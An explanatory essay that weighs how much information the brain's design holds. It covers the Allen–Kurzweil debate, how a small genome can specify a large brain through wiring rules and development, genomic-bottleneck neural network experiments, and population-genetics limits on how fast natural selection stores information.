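In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves also took up the question of how fast neuroscience could move, in an MIT Technology Review article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, they said, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely by 2045, the year for which Kurzweil had predicted the singularity.

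They based much of their case on what they called the "complexity brake." The more scientists learn about a natural system, they argued, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they said that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among its neurons. They thought this would slow AI research too.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this objection, arguing that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight because one also has to know how the parts work together. By this reasoning, a brain scan would have the same limitation.

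Kurzweil replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011). He complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, and had cited only an essay from 2001. He also returned to the genome to answer Allen and Greaves's claim that evolution and the environment had individually refined every circuit in the brain. Kurzweil argued that this was impossible because such a design would require vastly more information than the genome holds.

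Kurzweil's answer counters the idea that evolution designed each circuit separately, but it does little to counter Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake". A finished brain can look more complicated at every level of magnification even if the rules that produced it are short. The brake is therefore evidence that the rules will be hard to find, not that they are long. Even that evidence was thin. AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves offered no comparable measures of progress in brain science or AI, so readers could not tell whether slow progress would still be fast enough to reach the goal by 2045.

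### How the predictions turned out

Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. He was right, although a famous success in predicting protein structure, which is a different problem, can make him seem wrong.

A protein's structure is the three-dimensional shape into which its chain of amino acids folds. In 2010 Myers called this folding problem an unsolved but "essential first step". In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. DeepMind had trained it on the large collection of structures that biologists had determined by experiment, and the program compared each new sequence with related ones from other species.

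A protein's function includes what it binds to, which cells make it and when, and what changes in the cell as a result. A biologist would suspect from RHEB's shape that it works as a molecular switch, because other proteins with that shape do, but could not tell from the shape everything that the switch controls. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes, assembling its entire genome themselves, but could not say what 149 of the genes did.

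Myers also predicted that biologists would not have a complete, quantitative account of every protein involved in building and running the brain, and they still don't. Both predictions were fairly safe, because only complete knowledge would have proved them wrong. Neither is evidence about how many megabytes the brain's design takes up.

Kurzweil's two decades end in 2030, so his prediction has not yet failed. It will be hard to judge even then because, as Novella pointed out, "basic functions" is vague enough for Kurzweil to claim success at almost any time, and one could argue that neuroscientists already understood them in 2010.

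Computers have improved about as fast as the optimists expected. Ganapati reported an estimate by the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha that simulating the human brain would take 36.8 petaflops (36.8 million billion calculations a second) and 3.2 petabytes of memory, and that suitable machines were at least three years away. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 passed the speed requirement in 2013, and by the early 2020s the largest machines had enough memory, but no working simulation of a human brain followed. A commenter under Myers's second post had cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram as saying one could be built in ten years. Markram later helped found the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain.

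Maps of the brain's wiring have advanced further. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The mouse brain has some 70 million. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports an estimate that mapping it would take up to 17 years and that checking the computer's tracing of the neurons by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The author, who once found brain emulation absurd, now thinks three recent breakthroughs have opened a way forward. But a map does not explain how a brain works. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still cannot simulate everything the worm does.

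Copying a particular person's mind is further off. In 2025 a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology expected it to happen one day but wrote that "we're nowhere close" (quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*).

Not all of Kurzweil's other forecasts depend on understanding the brain. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked him how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, and he said 2029. According to the publisher's description, his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, forecasts AI above human level by the end of the 2020s. That forecast looks much less outlandish in 2026 than it did in 2010. It could come true even if Kurzweil was wrong about the method, since the progress so far has come mostly from training large neural networks on data rather than from reverse-engineering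 the brain.

Progress in AI has also weakened some of the arguments made by Kurzweil's critics. Speech recognition, Novella's example of diminishing returns, improved rapidly once engineers adopted deep neural networks in the early 2010s. Allen and Greaves's deadline of 2045 is still far away, but their doubts about understanding or duplicating the brain have held up better than their doubts about building AI from scratch.

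## How a small genome specifies a large brain

Kurzweil and Myers never agreed on whether the size of the genome limits the length of the brain's design. The idea is hard to accept because a finished brain seems to hold far more information than the genome it grew from. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined by some 10^14 synapses. Suppose someone wrote out the wiring as a list showing which neuron each synapse leads to. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10^9), or about 36, bits. The list would need:

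10^14 synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10^15 bits

3.6 × 10^15 bits ÷ 8 = 450 terabytes

That is about 580,000 times the size of the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" in *A critique of pure learning* (2019).

The genome of a very small animal has room to list every connection between its neurons. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection takes 302 × 302, or about 91,000, bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the capacity of the worm's genome at about 200 million bits, enough for about two thousand such tables. Even a mouse's brain has far too many connections for its genome to list this way. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a naive listing of them would take 10 terabytes.

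The genome can be small because it stores instructions for growing a brain rather than a list of the brain's connections. When wiring follows rules, the rules can be much shorter than the list, just as a program that computes a million digits of pi is much shorter than the digits. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a generative model, a compressed description that can produce new examples of something. On this account, genes that regulate one another form a network, natural selection adjusts the strengths of the links, and development decodes the result in each new individual.

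### Wiring rules

The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, though Zador concedes that a nervous system wired this way would probably not be very interesting. Chemical labels allow more useful rules. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry argued in the mid-twentieth century that a growing axon, the fibre through which a neuron sends signals, finds its target by recognising molecules on other cells.

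Dániel and Albert-László Barabási turned this idea into algebra in 2020, and *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) proposes applying their model to types of cell. A table X records which genes each cell type uses. A smaller table O records which pairs of gene products lead two cells to connect. Multiplying them gives the wiring W between every pair of types:

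W = X · O · Xᵀ

With 1,000 cell types and 50 genes, W has a million entries, but X and O together have only 52,500. Adding more cells of each type doesn't add entries to X or O.

Giving every neuron its own label would bring back the original problem. Hassan and Hiesinger (2015), in *Beyond Molecular Codes*, find it hard to conceive of a molecular address code that could unambiguously specify a complex circuit. They argue that simple rules of pattern formation may be enough. For example, a cell that starts turning into a neuron can stop its immediate neighbours from doing the same. This produces evenly spaced neurons, although no gene encodes their positions.

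Growth can also supply the labels. *Constructive connectomics* describes a scheme in which dividing cells form a family tree and related cells have similar patterns of active genes. The patterns therefore change gradually across the tissue, and axons can follow these gradients. *A data-driven framework linking the connectome to spatial gene expression gradients* provides some support for such gradients in real brains by reconstructing the mouse brain's wiring pattern from maps of gene activity. But the method learned from the known wiring, and the maps are a product of development, so the result does not show how short the underlying rules are.

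### The upper bound, and the cell as interpreter

If the starting conditions fully determined how a brain develops, one could obtain the wiring of a newborn's brain by simulating the fertilised egg in the womb until birth. The program would need to contain the genome, a description of the egg and womb, and the laws of physics. Its length gives an upper bound:

K(newborn brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg, womb and physical law) + c

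Here c is the small extra length needed to join the parts and stop the simulation at the right moment. The bound holds however many interactions the simulation involves, because running a program for longer does not make its text longer. The interactions Myers pointed to can add information, in this sense, only by drawing on something outside the program, such as chance or experience.

The first term is at most 775 megabytes. Nobody has measured the second, but it needs to describe only the features of a human egg that affect development. It can leave out the exact positions of the egg's atoms, of which there are around 10^17 and which would take far more space to record than a list of the brain's synapses. Development cannot depend on those positions, because heat constantly jostles the atoms and eggs develop anyway.

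The information in some of these features is easy to estimate. Recording the amount of each of 20,000 proteins to one part in a thousand takes 10 bits per protein, or 25 kilobytes in total. The genome also has about 28 million sites where a cell can attach a chemical mark that affects gene activity. At one bit per site, those add 3.5 megabytes, although the early embryo erases most of the marks. The arrangement of molecules inside the egg would add more. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the second term is measured in megabytes rather than terabytes.

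The basic equations for atoms and molecules fit on a page, but a simulation that used only those equations would be impractically slow. A faster one would need extra code for how proteins fold and bind, which would make the program longer.

The genome already accounts for much of the egg, since the mother's cells built it using nearly the same genes. Cloning provides some evidence about the rest. In 2001 a cow gave birth to a gaur, a wild Asian ox, after the company Advanced Cell Technology put the nucleus of a gaur's skin cell into a cow's egg. The calf died of an infection two days later, but it was recognisably a gaur, so most of what distinguishes the two species must have been in the nucleus. Embryos made from more distantly related species usually stop growing early, so a genome does not work in just any species' egg.

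An engineer would need to reproduce the egg only if they wanted to run the genome as it stands. Someone who knew what the wiring rules achieve could write them in an ordinary programming language. A cell needs many proteins to steer an axon along a chemical gradient, but a program could do it in a few lines. The program could still be longer than expected if brains rely on chemistry that it must imitate, such as neuromodulators, which spread through whole regions and change how neurons respond.

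### Chance in development

Real development is partly random. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) points to developmental noise, random fluctuations in gene activity and environmental influences, none of which anyone could predict from the genome. Even identical twins have differently wired brains. The bound for one particular baby therefore needs another term:

K(this newborn brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg, womb and physical law) + K(chance events) + c

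The new term could be enormous. Suppose each of 10^13 synapses forms on a neuron chosen at random from a thousand nearby. A record of the outcomes in one baby would take about 10 bits per synapse, or 12.5 terabytes in total. But the instruction "connect to a random nearby neuron" takes one line of code. To get a working brain, an engineer needs that line and a source of random numbers, not the record.

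This assumes that a reasonable share of the possible outcomes would work. If half of them did, an engineer would need two attempts on average. Most babies are born with working brains, so evolution seems to have produced a process that works despite random variation.

*Lost in translation* compares the genome's 6 billion bits with an estimated 10^14 bits for the brain, at one bit per synapse, and draws the stronger conclusion that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. Brains do vary, but the mismatch alone cannot prove it, because a short rule without randomness can build the same vast network every time, as the grid rule does.

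### Growth without shortcuts

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger says in an interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, 2022) that a bit-by-bit description of the finished brain would be very long, whereas the information needed to grow it would be "very little". But he argues that nobody can work out the finished brain from those instructions without growing it. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, he describes growth as an algorithmic process that requires time and energy and has no shortcuts.

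A simple program called Rule 110 shows how a short description can produce something complex. It starts with a row of black and white cells and computes each new row from the one before. Each cell's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so the whole rule takes eight bits. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a universal computer can, so no general method can predict what every starting row will lead to.

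In an embryo, each step of growth changes how cells use the genome at the next step. Hiesinger compares the genome to a book in which a cell can open a particular page only if the cell contains an unlikely combination of, say, 30 proteins. Those proteins are present because of earlier steps of growth. Hiesinger argues in *Brain wiring with composite instructions* (2020) that a single molecule need not have any intuitive connection to the instruction it helps to carry out. So a biologist who searched the genome for the gene behind the brain's learning algorithm might not find one.

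If Hiesinger is right, having the complete genome does not give researchers the design in a form they can understand. This supports Myers on the practical question but does not change the upper bound.

Hiesinger goes further and suggests, less convincingly, that human-like artificial intelligence would also need growth and evolution. An engineer who wants a network that learns well does not need the particular one that an embryo grows, and can copy an artificial network without growing it again. Hiesinger himself says that evolving genomes to grow networks for a specific task took him and his colleagues far more time and energy than training the networks would have.

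### What animals can do at birth

In his 2019 essay, Zador mainly argues that most animal behaviour is innate and comes from wiring that the genome specifies, not from a clever learning algorithm. For example, colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they are born. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

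Zador also compares children with artificial networks. One system for answering questions about images learned from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second would need almost four months without sleep to hear as many answers. Some AI researchers inferred that children must have a much better algorithm for learning without labels, but Zador thinks their advantage comes mostly from what evolution has built in.

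His evolutionary argument is that a species born with 98 per cent of its adult ability will usually outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and takes a month to catch up. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes too fast for evolution to keep up. An animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, for example, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

Zador's best examples come from animals that have little time to learn, and he calls humans an outlier because of their long childhood. He also says innate and learned abilities work together. Rat pups, for example, form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, though the pups learn the content of each map.

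This evidence suggests that Turing's child machine would need more than blank sheets and a learning algorithm. It does not raise the upper bound, because the genome's length already accounts for whatever animals inherit through it. It is a bigger problem for someone who hopes for 10,000 lines of code than for someone who would accept 25 megabytes.

Zador adds that the bottleneck may be useful, since a small genome favours general rules over special cases. He notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could have given humans a larger one. But most of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeats, so its genome may hold no more instructions for building an animal than ours does.

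### Passing a network through an artificial genome

Grid rules and chemical labels explain repetitive wiring, but they do not obviously explain how a genome could store a specific skill, such as building a web. Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador tested this with two artificial neural networks. The larger one performed a task, and the smaller one acted as its genome by generating the weights that set the strength of the larger network's connections.

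For handwritten digit recognition, the researchers gave each neuron in the large network a ten-bit label. The genome network took the labels of two neurons and produced the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every connection produced all the weights of the large network.

The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights. The genome network then generated a new, imperfect set of weights for the large network. They repeated this cycle 500 times for the image tasks, starting each new round from the generated weights. They then measured how well the large network performed with newly generated weights, before any further training.

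| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Before training | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | 3,570-fold | Close to fully trained | – |
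| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to fully trained | – |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, performance fell to 10 per cent, which is what guessing would score on either image task. So the genome network had learned where each weight belonged, not only which values were common.

The compression factors are less impressive than they look, because the large networks had more weights than they needed. A simple linear classifier with 7,850 weights is 81 times smaller than the large network and still reads about 92 per cent of the same digits correctly. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that pruning, a standard technique, can remove 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy.

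Compression gave the photograph network a head start but did not make it learn faster. It also did not always help with a new task, as a network generated from the digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Going from photographs to house numbers worked better. The compressed version helped as much as copying the whole trained network, with 92 times fewer numbers to transfer. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for direct copying. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning.

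The HalfCheetah results suggest that a bottleneck can also discard poor strategies. Networks that started from random weights often learned to move by tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs. The compressed networks ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

The main limitation of this evidence for the compact-algorithm thesis is that the genome networks stored learned content, such as how to tell a 3 from an 8, while the researchers supplied the learning algorithm. The experiments show that some innate skills can be specified briefly, but they do not test how short the description of a general learner could be.

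### Grown and generated networks since 2024

Shuvaev and colleagues say that their genome network is not a realistic model of development. It also inherits what the large network learned during its "lifetime", which real genomes cannot do. *Complex computation from developmental priors* instead uses a genetic wiring model to build innate abilities into a network's initial connections. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a stochastic genomic bottleneck, which stores a range of likely values for each weight rather than one value. This is closer to real development, which is partly random.

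Animals also have to function while their brains are still growing. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) uses simulated evolution to find a compact generator of neural wiring. The generator takes the neurons' positions and the animal's age as inputs, so one description covers the networks at every stage of growth.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) studied how the size of a network's description grows as its task gets harder. Their network read a string of binary digits and had to report whether the last two digits contained an odd number of ones, then the last three, and so on up to 40. It gained a copy of the same module for each step. With 80 neurons per module, training the links between modules directly would require learning 38 sets of 6,400 weights, or 243,200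 in all. Instead, a genome network with three layers of 16 neurons generated the links, and its size stayed almost constant as the task got harder. When modules had fewer than 60 neurons, the generated links also withstood random disturbance better than directly trained ones. The task suits this method unusually well because each extra digit requires much the same operation.

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports an 8.4-fold "competence advantage" for networks grown from a small artificial genome over randomly wired ones. But the comparison included only 65 competent random networks, and their weights followed a different distribution from those of the grown networks. It also left out other compact encodings, so the advantage may have little to do with growth itself.

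### From artificial genomes to real ones

Artificial networks can show that a compact rule can produce a large network with a specific skill, but not how long the human brain's rules are. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest usable genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, because the labels need to be just long enough to tell the neurons apart. For 86 billion neurons, labels of 37 binary digits are enough. A genome network with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, like one used for handwritten digits, would then need about 2,600 parameters to assign a weight to every pair of neurons in a human brain, though there is no reason to expect a brain wired this way to do anything useful.

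The compression factors do not carry over to the human brain either. The highest in the table is 3,570, while compressing a full list of human synapses to fit in the genome would take a factor of 580,000. The factor would be about 7 million if the list had to fit in the 64 megabytes of DNA that Rands and colleagues found to be under selection. Chance and experience can settle most of the connections, so the gap is not evidence against a short design. A more direct test would pass a learning algorithm through the bottleneck along with the wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their work but did not try it.

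## How fast natural selection can store information

The genome's length limits how much information it can hold, but some researchers have looked for a tighter limit in the evolutionary process that produced it. Mutations are random, and natural selection affects which of them spread. If selection can add only a limited number of bits per generation, or protect only a limited number from new mutations, then the information in the brain's innate design is limited regardless of the genome's length.

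In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the population geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that something would arise by chance. If one random genome in 2^K would build a working organism, a genome that does so holds K bits.

A limit on this quantity also limits description length. In a long numbered list of random genomes, the first one that works will probably be around number 2^K, which takes about K bits to write down. A short program can generate a list that is random for practical purposes, so the program and the number together describe a working genome.

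### Three bits from sixteen children

Suppose each pair of parents has 16 children and the population stays the same size, so that on average only two of the 16 go on to breed. Selection does the most it can if those two are always the best. A combination of genes that one newborn in eight carries could then take over the whole population in a single generation. Its frequency would rise from 1/8 to 1, which is a gain of:

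log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits

A rarer combination takes longer, because selection can multiply its frequency by at most eight each generation. One that started in a single newborn out of 2^30 would need at least ten generations. With n children per pair, the limit is log₂(n/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four children and about nine for a thousand. Real selection is weaker because many animals die by accident.

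The calculation assumes that parents pass on the combination intact. This is true of bacteria that reproduce by dividing, but sexual reproduction breaks up combinations and forms new ones every generation. Most of the later disagreement is about how much difference this makes.

### Haldane's cost of selection

J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, calculated in 1957 how many deaths it takes to replace one version of a gene with a better one. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane’s Dilemma*, goes through the derivation. Let p be the fraction of the population with the better version and q the fraction with the old one, and suppose that carriers of the old version leave a fraction s fewer offspring. In each generation, about sq of the population dies or fails to breed because of this disadvantage, while p grows by about spq. The deaths per unit of growth are therefore 1/p. Adding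 these up as p rises from its starting value p₀ to 1 gives:

total cost = ln(1/p₀)

If one individual in a thousand has the better version at the start, replacing the other version takes a number of deaths equal to 6.9 times the population, or 6,900 deaths in a population of 1,000. A larger advantage speeds up the replacement but does not reduce the number of deaths.

Selection must remove more individuals to replace a gene version in animals with two copies of each gene, because the old version can mask the new one. Haldane took 30 times the population size as a typical total. If selection can remove a tenth of a mammal population in each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations. Nelson argues that biologists have neglected this limit, which he says would allow only about 3,300 adaptive differences between humans and chimpanzees.

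Haldane's cost of selection, which counts deaths, converts directly into Kimura's bits. A gene version that starts at frequency p₀ gains log₂(1/p₀) bits by spreading to the whole population, so in the simplest case each bit requires deaths equal to ln 2, or 0.69, times the population size. If selection removed a tenth of the population each generation, it would add 0.14 bits per generation.

Under this accounting, selection can replace only a few genes at once. Nelson repeats an argument by the evolutionary biologist George Williams, who imagined 10,000 genes being replaced at the same time, each by a version with a one per cent advantage. If an average individual had the worse version of 1,000 of them, its fitness would be 0.99^1000, or 0.004 per cent of the best possible. For that individual to leave one offspring, an individual with the better version of every gene would have to leave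 over 23,000.

But a perfect individual would almost certainly never exist. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens made the same point about the corresponding argument for harmful mutations. If the genes vary independently, the number of bad versions per individual has a standard deviation of about 30. An individual one standard deviation better than average would have 970 of them and leave about 35 per cent more offspring, which is quite possible for a mammal.

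In *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* (1995), Kimura later calculated how many genes could undergo favourable replacement at the same time, and found a limit that grows with population size. If a tenth of a species' reproductive capacity is available for this, the limit is about 0.05 times the effective population size (roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation). For 10,000 breeding individuals, this allows about 500 simultaneous replacements.

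### Worden's limit and MacKay's

The physicist Robert Worden published a general speed limit on evolution in 1995, and he restates and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). He counts information in bodies and behaviour rather than in DNA. A species whose members all have blue eyes has one bit more than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. Halving the spread of body weights, from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5, also adds one bit.

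Worden's limit for all traits together is log₂(n/2), as in the simple case, which is typically a few bits per generation. Any one part of the body gets only a share of this, usually a small fraction of a bit. He argued that the limit also holds for species that reproduce sexually or live in partly separate groups, though he granted that his mathematics was not rigorous.

Worden then applies the limit to brains. Animals with complex eyes, and presumably complex brains, lived 540 million years ago, and he estimates that 100 million generations have passed since. If the brain gained a tenth of a bit in each generation, its design would hold about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. At Kurzweil's 25 bytes a line, that is 50,000 lines of code, close to Carmack's "tens of thousands". The tenth of a bit is only an illustration, but if the limit behind it were sound, it would support the compact-algorithm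 thesis more strongly than the size of the genome does.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in *Rate of Information Acquisition by a Species Subject to Natural Selection*. In his model, each genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

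If mutation is the only source of variation, this population gains up to about one bit per generation, as Worden's limit would suggest. With sexual reproduction, it gains about √G bits per generation, or about 10,000 for a genome of G = 10^8 bits. Like the number of heads in G coin tosses, the number of good bits in a random genome averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. The survivors then mate, and mixing their genomes restores most of the variation, so selection can repeat the gain.

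MacKay attributed the difference to competition between individuals in his model, whereas in Worden's an individual's genes fix its chance of having children regardless of its rivals. Worden considers this irrelevant and attributes the difference to MacKay's assumption that fitness is additive. How well a protein works is not a sum of contributions from its individual letters, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one enzyme is missing. Worden says an eye or a brain is similarly useless until many details fit together. He also objects that MacKay starts with good and bad versions in equal numbers, when useful mutations are rare and a species may wait a long time for one.

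The objection about waiting is a good one, and the one about additivity is good for some genes. But enzymes in a chain can vary in efficiency without failing completely. If each slightly worse gene version multiplies fitness by 0.99, ranking individuals by fitness is the same as ranking them by how few worse versions they have. MacKay's model selects by rank, so it would give the same result as if fitness were additive. The model fails if a gene version is useful only in the presence of many others.

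Worden also gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20 per cent. It is too unlikely to arise in one step, so he divides it into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread from one individual in 16 to half the population. He assumes the stages spread one after another, so all ten take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, and he can think of no way for sex to speed this up. His calculation holds if every stage depends on the one before, but if each were useful by itself, all ten could spread at once through different families, and mating would bring them together.

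### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

A slow process can store a lot of information if it has enough time and does not lose what it has already stored. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), written ten years after his argument from raw genome length, Yudkowsky used the risk of such loss to set an upper limit on how much information natural selection can store.

He began with the principle of "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills its carrier at once disappears with that single death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death. Either way, a stable population has to lose about one individual for each harmful mutation. Keeping an unimportant letter of DNA intact therefore takes as much selection as keeping an important one.

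Yudkowsky then put in numbers for mammals. Copying errors affect about one letter in 10^8 per generation, and he estimated selection at roughly one bit per generation, as when two of four children survive. He concluded that selection could protect about 10^8 letters:

10^8 letters × 2 bits = 2 × 10^8 bits = 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky's figure of 25 megabytes covers the whole body, though it happens to match Kurzweil's figure for the brain. In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's core learning algorithms must also fit into 25 megabytes.

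The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the commenters, pointed out that a genome could hold far more than 10^8 bits if it used an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over many symbols so that a few damaged ones can be repaired from the rest. He thought it unlikely that evolution had found such a code. He added that Yudkowsky's argument was testable, because it implied that no organism has more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. Humans appear to be a counterexample, since Christmas and colleagues later found over three times that much human DNA under selection.

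The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the objection that refuted the calculation. Suppose two parents each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. Sex shuffles these, so two of their four children might have 110 good genes and the other two 90. If the worse two die, each surviving child has ten fewer bad genes than either parent, a change made in one generation. One death can remove many harmful mutations because they tend to be concentrated in the same individuals.

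Yudkowsky replied that a gain of this kind isn't worth ten bits. If someone sends ten binary digits that each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the receiver has not learned six of them, because the receiver can't tell which ones are right. Wei Dai agreed and calculated that the ten digits together carry only 0.29 bits.

He illustrated the puzzle with an exam of 100 true-or-false questions. Alice knows none of the answers, and Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, she can expect 50.5 correct answers. If he instead tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, she can give that answer throughout and expect about 54, because the bit slightly improves her chances on every question.

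The same reasoning helps reconcile MacKay's result with the older limits. In his model, the first generation adds 0.4√G good sites to a random genome, but each site is only slightly more likely to be good than before, so the total information gain is about half a bit, whatever the length of the genome. The total then grows with the square of the number of generations, to about 4 bits after three generations and 46 after ten. The population therefore stays within the one-bit limit at first and exceeds it in the third generation.

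Yudkowsky tested his argument by writing a simulation in which each pair had four children and the better half of the population survived. At an error rate of 0.1 per letter, he expected selection to preserve 10 bits, but it preserved 20. Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster, with 1,000 individuals and genomes of 1,000 letters, and tried error rates from 0.03 to 0.14. The amount preserved rose as 1/μ², where μ is the error rate, rather than 1/μ, as Yudkowsky had predicted. Running the simulation for 5,000 generations instead of 300 changed little. At an error rate of 0.005, the population kept about 947 of the 1,000 letters intact.

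Another commenter removed sex from the program. The population then preserved 6 bits at an error rate of 0.1, about 12 at 0.05 and 27 at 0.025, so Yudkowsky's 1/μ was roughly right for asexual species.

LessWrong's wiki gives a short explanation for the square. Suppose an average individual carries B bad mutations. The number varies between individuals by about √B, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √B. A genome of G letters acquires μG new mutations per generation, and the two balance when

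√B = μG, so B = μ²G²

The genome preserves most of its information only if B is well below G, which is true as long as G is well below 1/μ². For mammals, 1/μ² is 10^16, about three million times the length of the human genome.

Yudkowsky said the result made no sense to him and asked whether any professional evolutionary theorists were reading. He put a warning at the top of the post and told readers not to cite his calculation. He kept the broader idea of a limit, which he had taken from Williams and others. He argued that species do not visibly gain thousands of bits per generation, that a dog is no more complex than a dinosaur, and that a fully meaningful genome ought to contain more than 25,000 genes. The gene count is weak evidence because it leaves out most of the DNA under selection.

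### Sending a message in flies

The computer scientist Chris Watkins derived the inverse square in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008). He imagines that Alice is in prison and can communicate with Bob only by breeding fruit flies. For many generations, she chooses which flies may breed, then she releases them. Bob catches one, reads its genome and decodes her message. The longest message she can reliably send is the most information that selection can put into a genome. Bob may catch only one fly because each member of a species must carry the instructions for building itself.

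In the mathematical version, a genome is a string of L binary digits. Alice picks an ideal string and, in each generation, breeds from the half of the flies that match it best. She can keep nearly all the flies identical to her ideal only if L is less than about ln 2/μ, where μ is the mutation rate per digit. In longer genomes, mutations introduce errors faster than she can remove them. The chemist Manfred Eigen had found the same limit in his work on the origin of life.

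Watkins then considers genomes so long that each digit matches the ideal only slightly more than half the time. Bob learns almost nothing from a single digit, but the total across the whole genome approaches 0.115/μ² bits. With an error rate μ of one in a thousand, this is about 115,000 bits, compared with 690 for the short genome. Watkins describes such a genome as, in a sense, an error-correcting code. Using the loophole that Aaronson thought evolution had probably missed may therefore require only sex and a long genome, without any special machinery.

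Without sex, the capacity falls to the order of ln(N)/μ, where N is the number of flies. A simulation of 500 flies with genomes of up to a million digits confirmed that sexual breeding has a large advantage at low error rates.

Two of Watkins's conditions are hard for mammals to meet. First, the population must exceed about 1/(4μ), which is 25 million at the human error rate, but the effective population of our ancestors was probably closer to 10,000. Second, the organism must be able to use a message spread so thinly. Watkins thinks gene regulation and development might be robust enough, but he does not know whether evolution tends to produce codes of this kind. He repeats in a later set of slides, *Precision of adaptation*, that only "distributed genetic codes" can use the extra capacity.

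### The price of a bit

Hledík and colleagues worked out how these limits depend on population size and the strength of selection. They measure the cost of selection, C, by how far it biases the choice of a parent:

C = Σ x w log₂ w

The sum runs over all genotypes in the population, where x is a genotype's frequency and w is its fitness relative to the average. If only the best half of the population breeds, w is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, and the sum is one bit. If only the best eighth breeds, as in the example of the 16 children, the sum is three bits.

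They then prove that the information gained in one generation, ΔD, cannot exceed

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

Here N is the population size, ⟨C⟩ is the average cost, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones. The bound contains N because C applies to the choice of a single parent, and producing the next generation takes kN such choices. D covers all of selection's effects on the population's genetic make-up, so the information in a typical genome, or in the body it builds, cannot exceed D.

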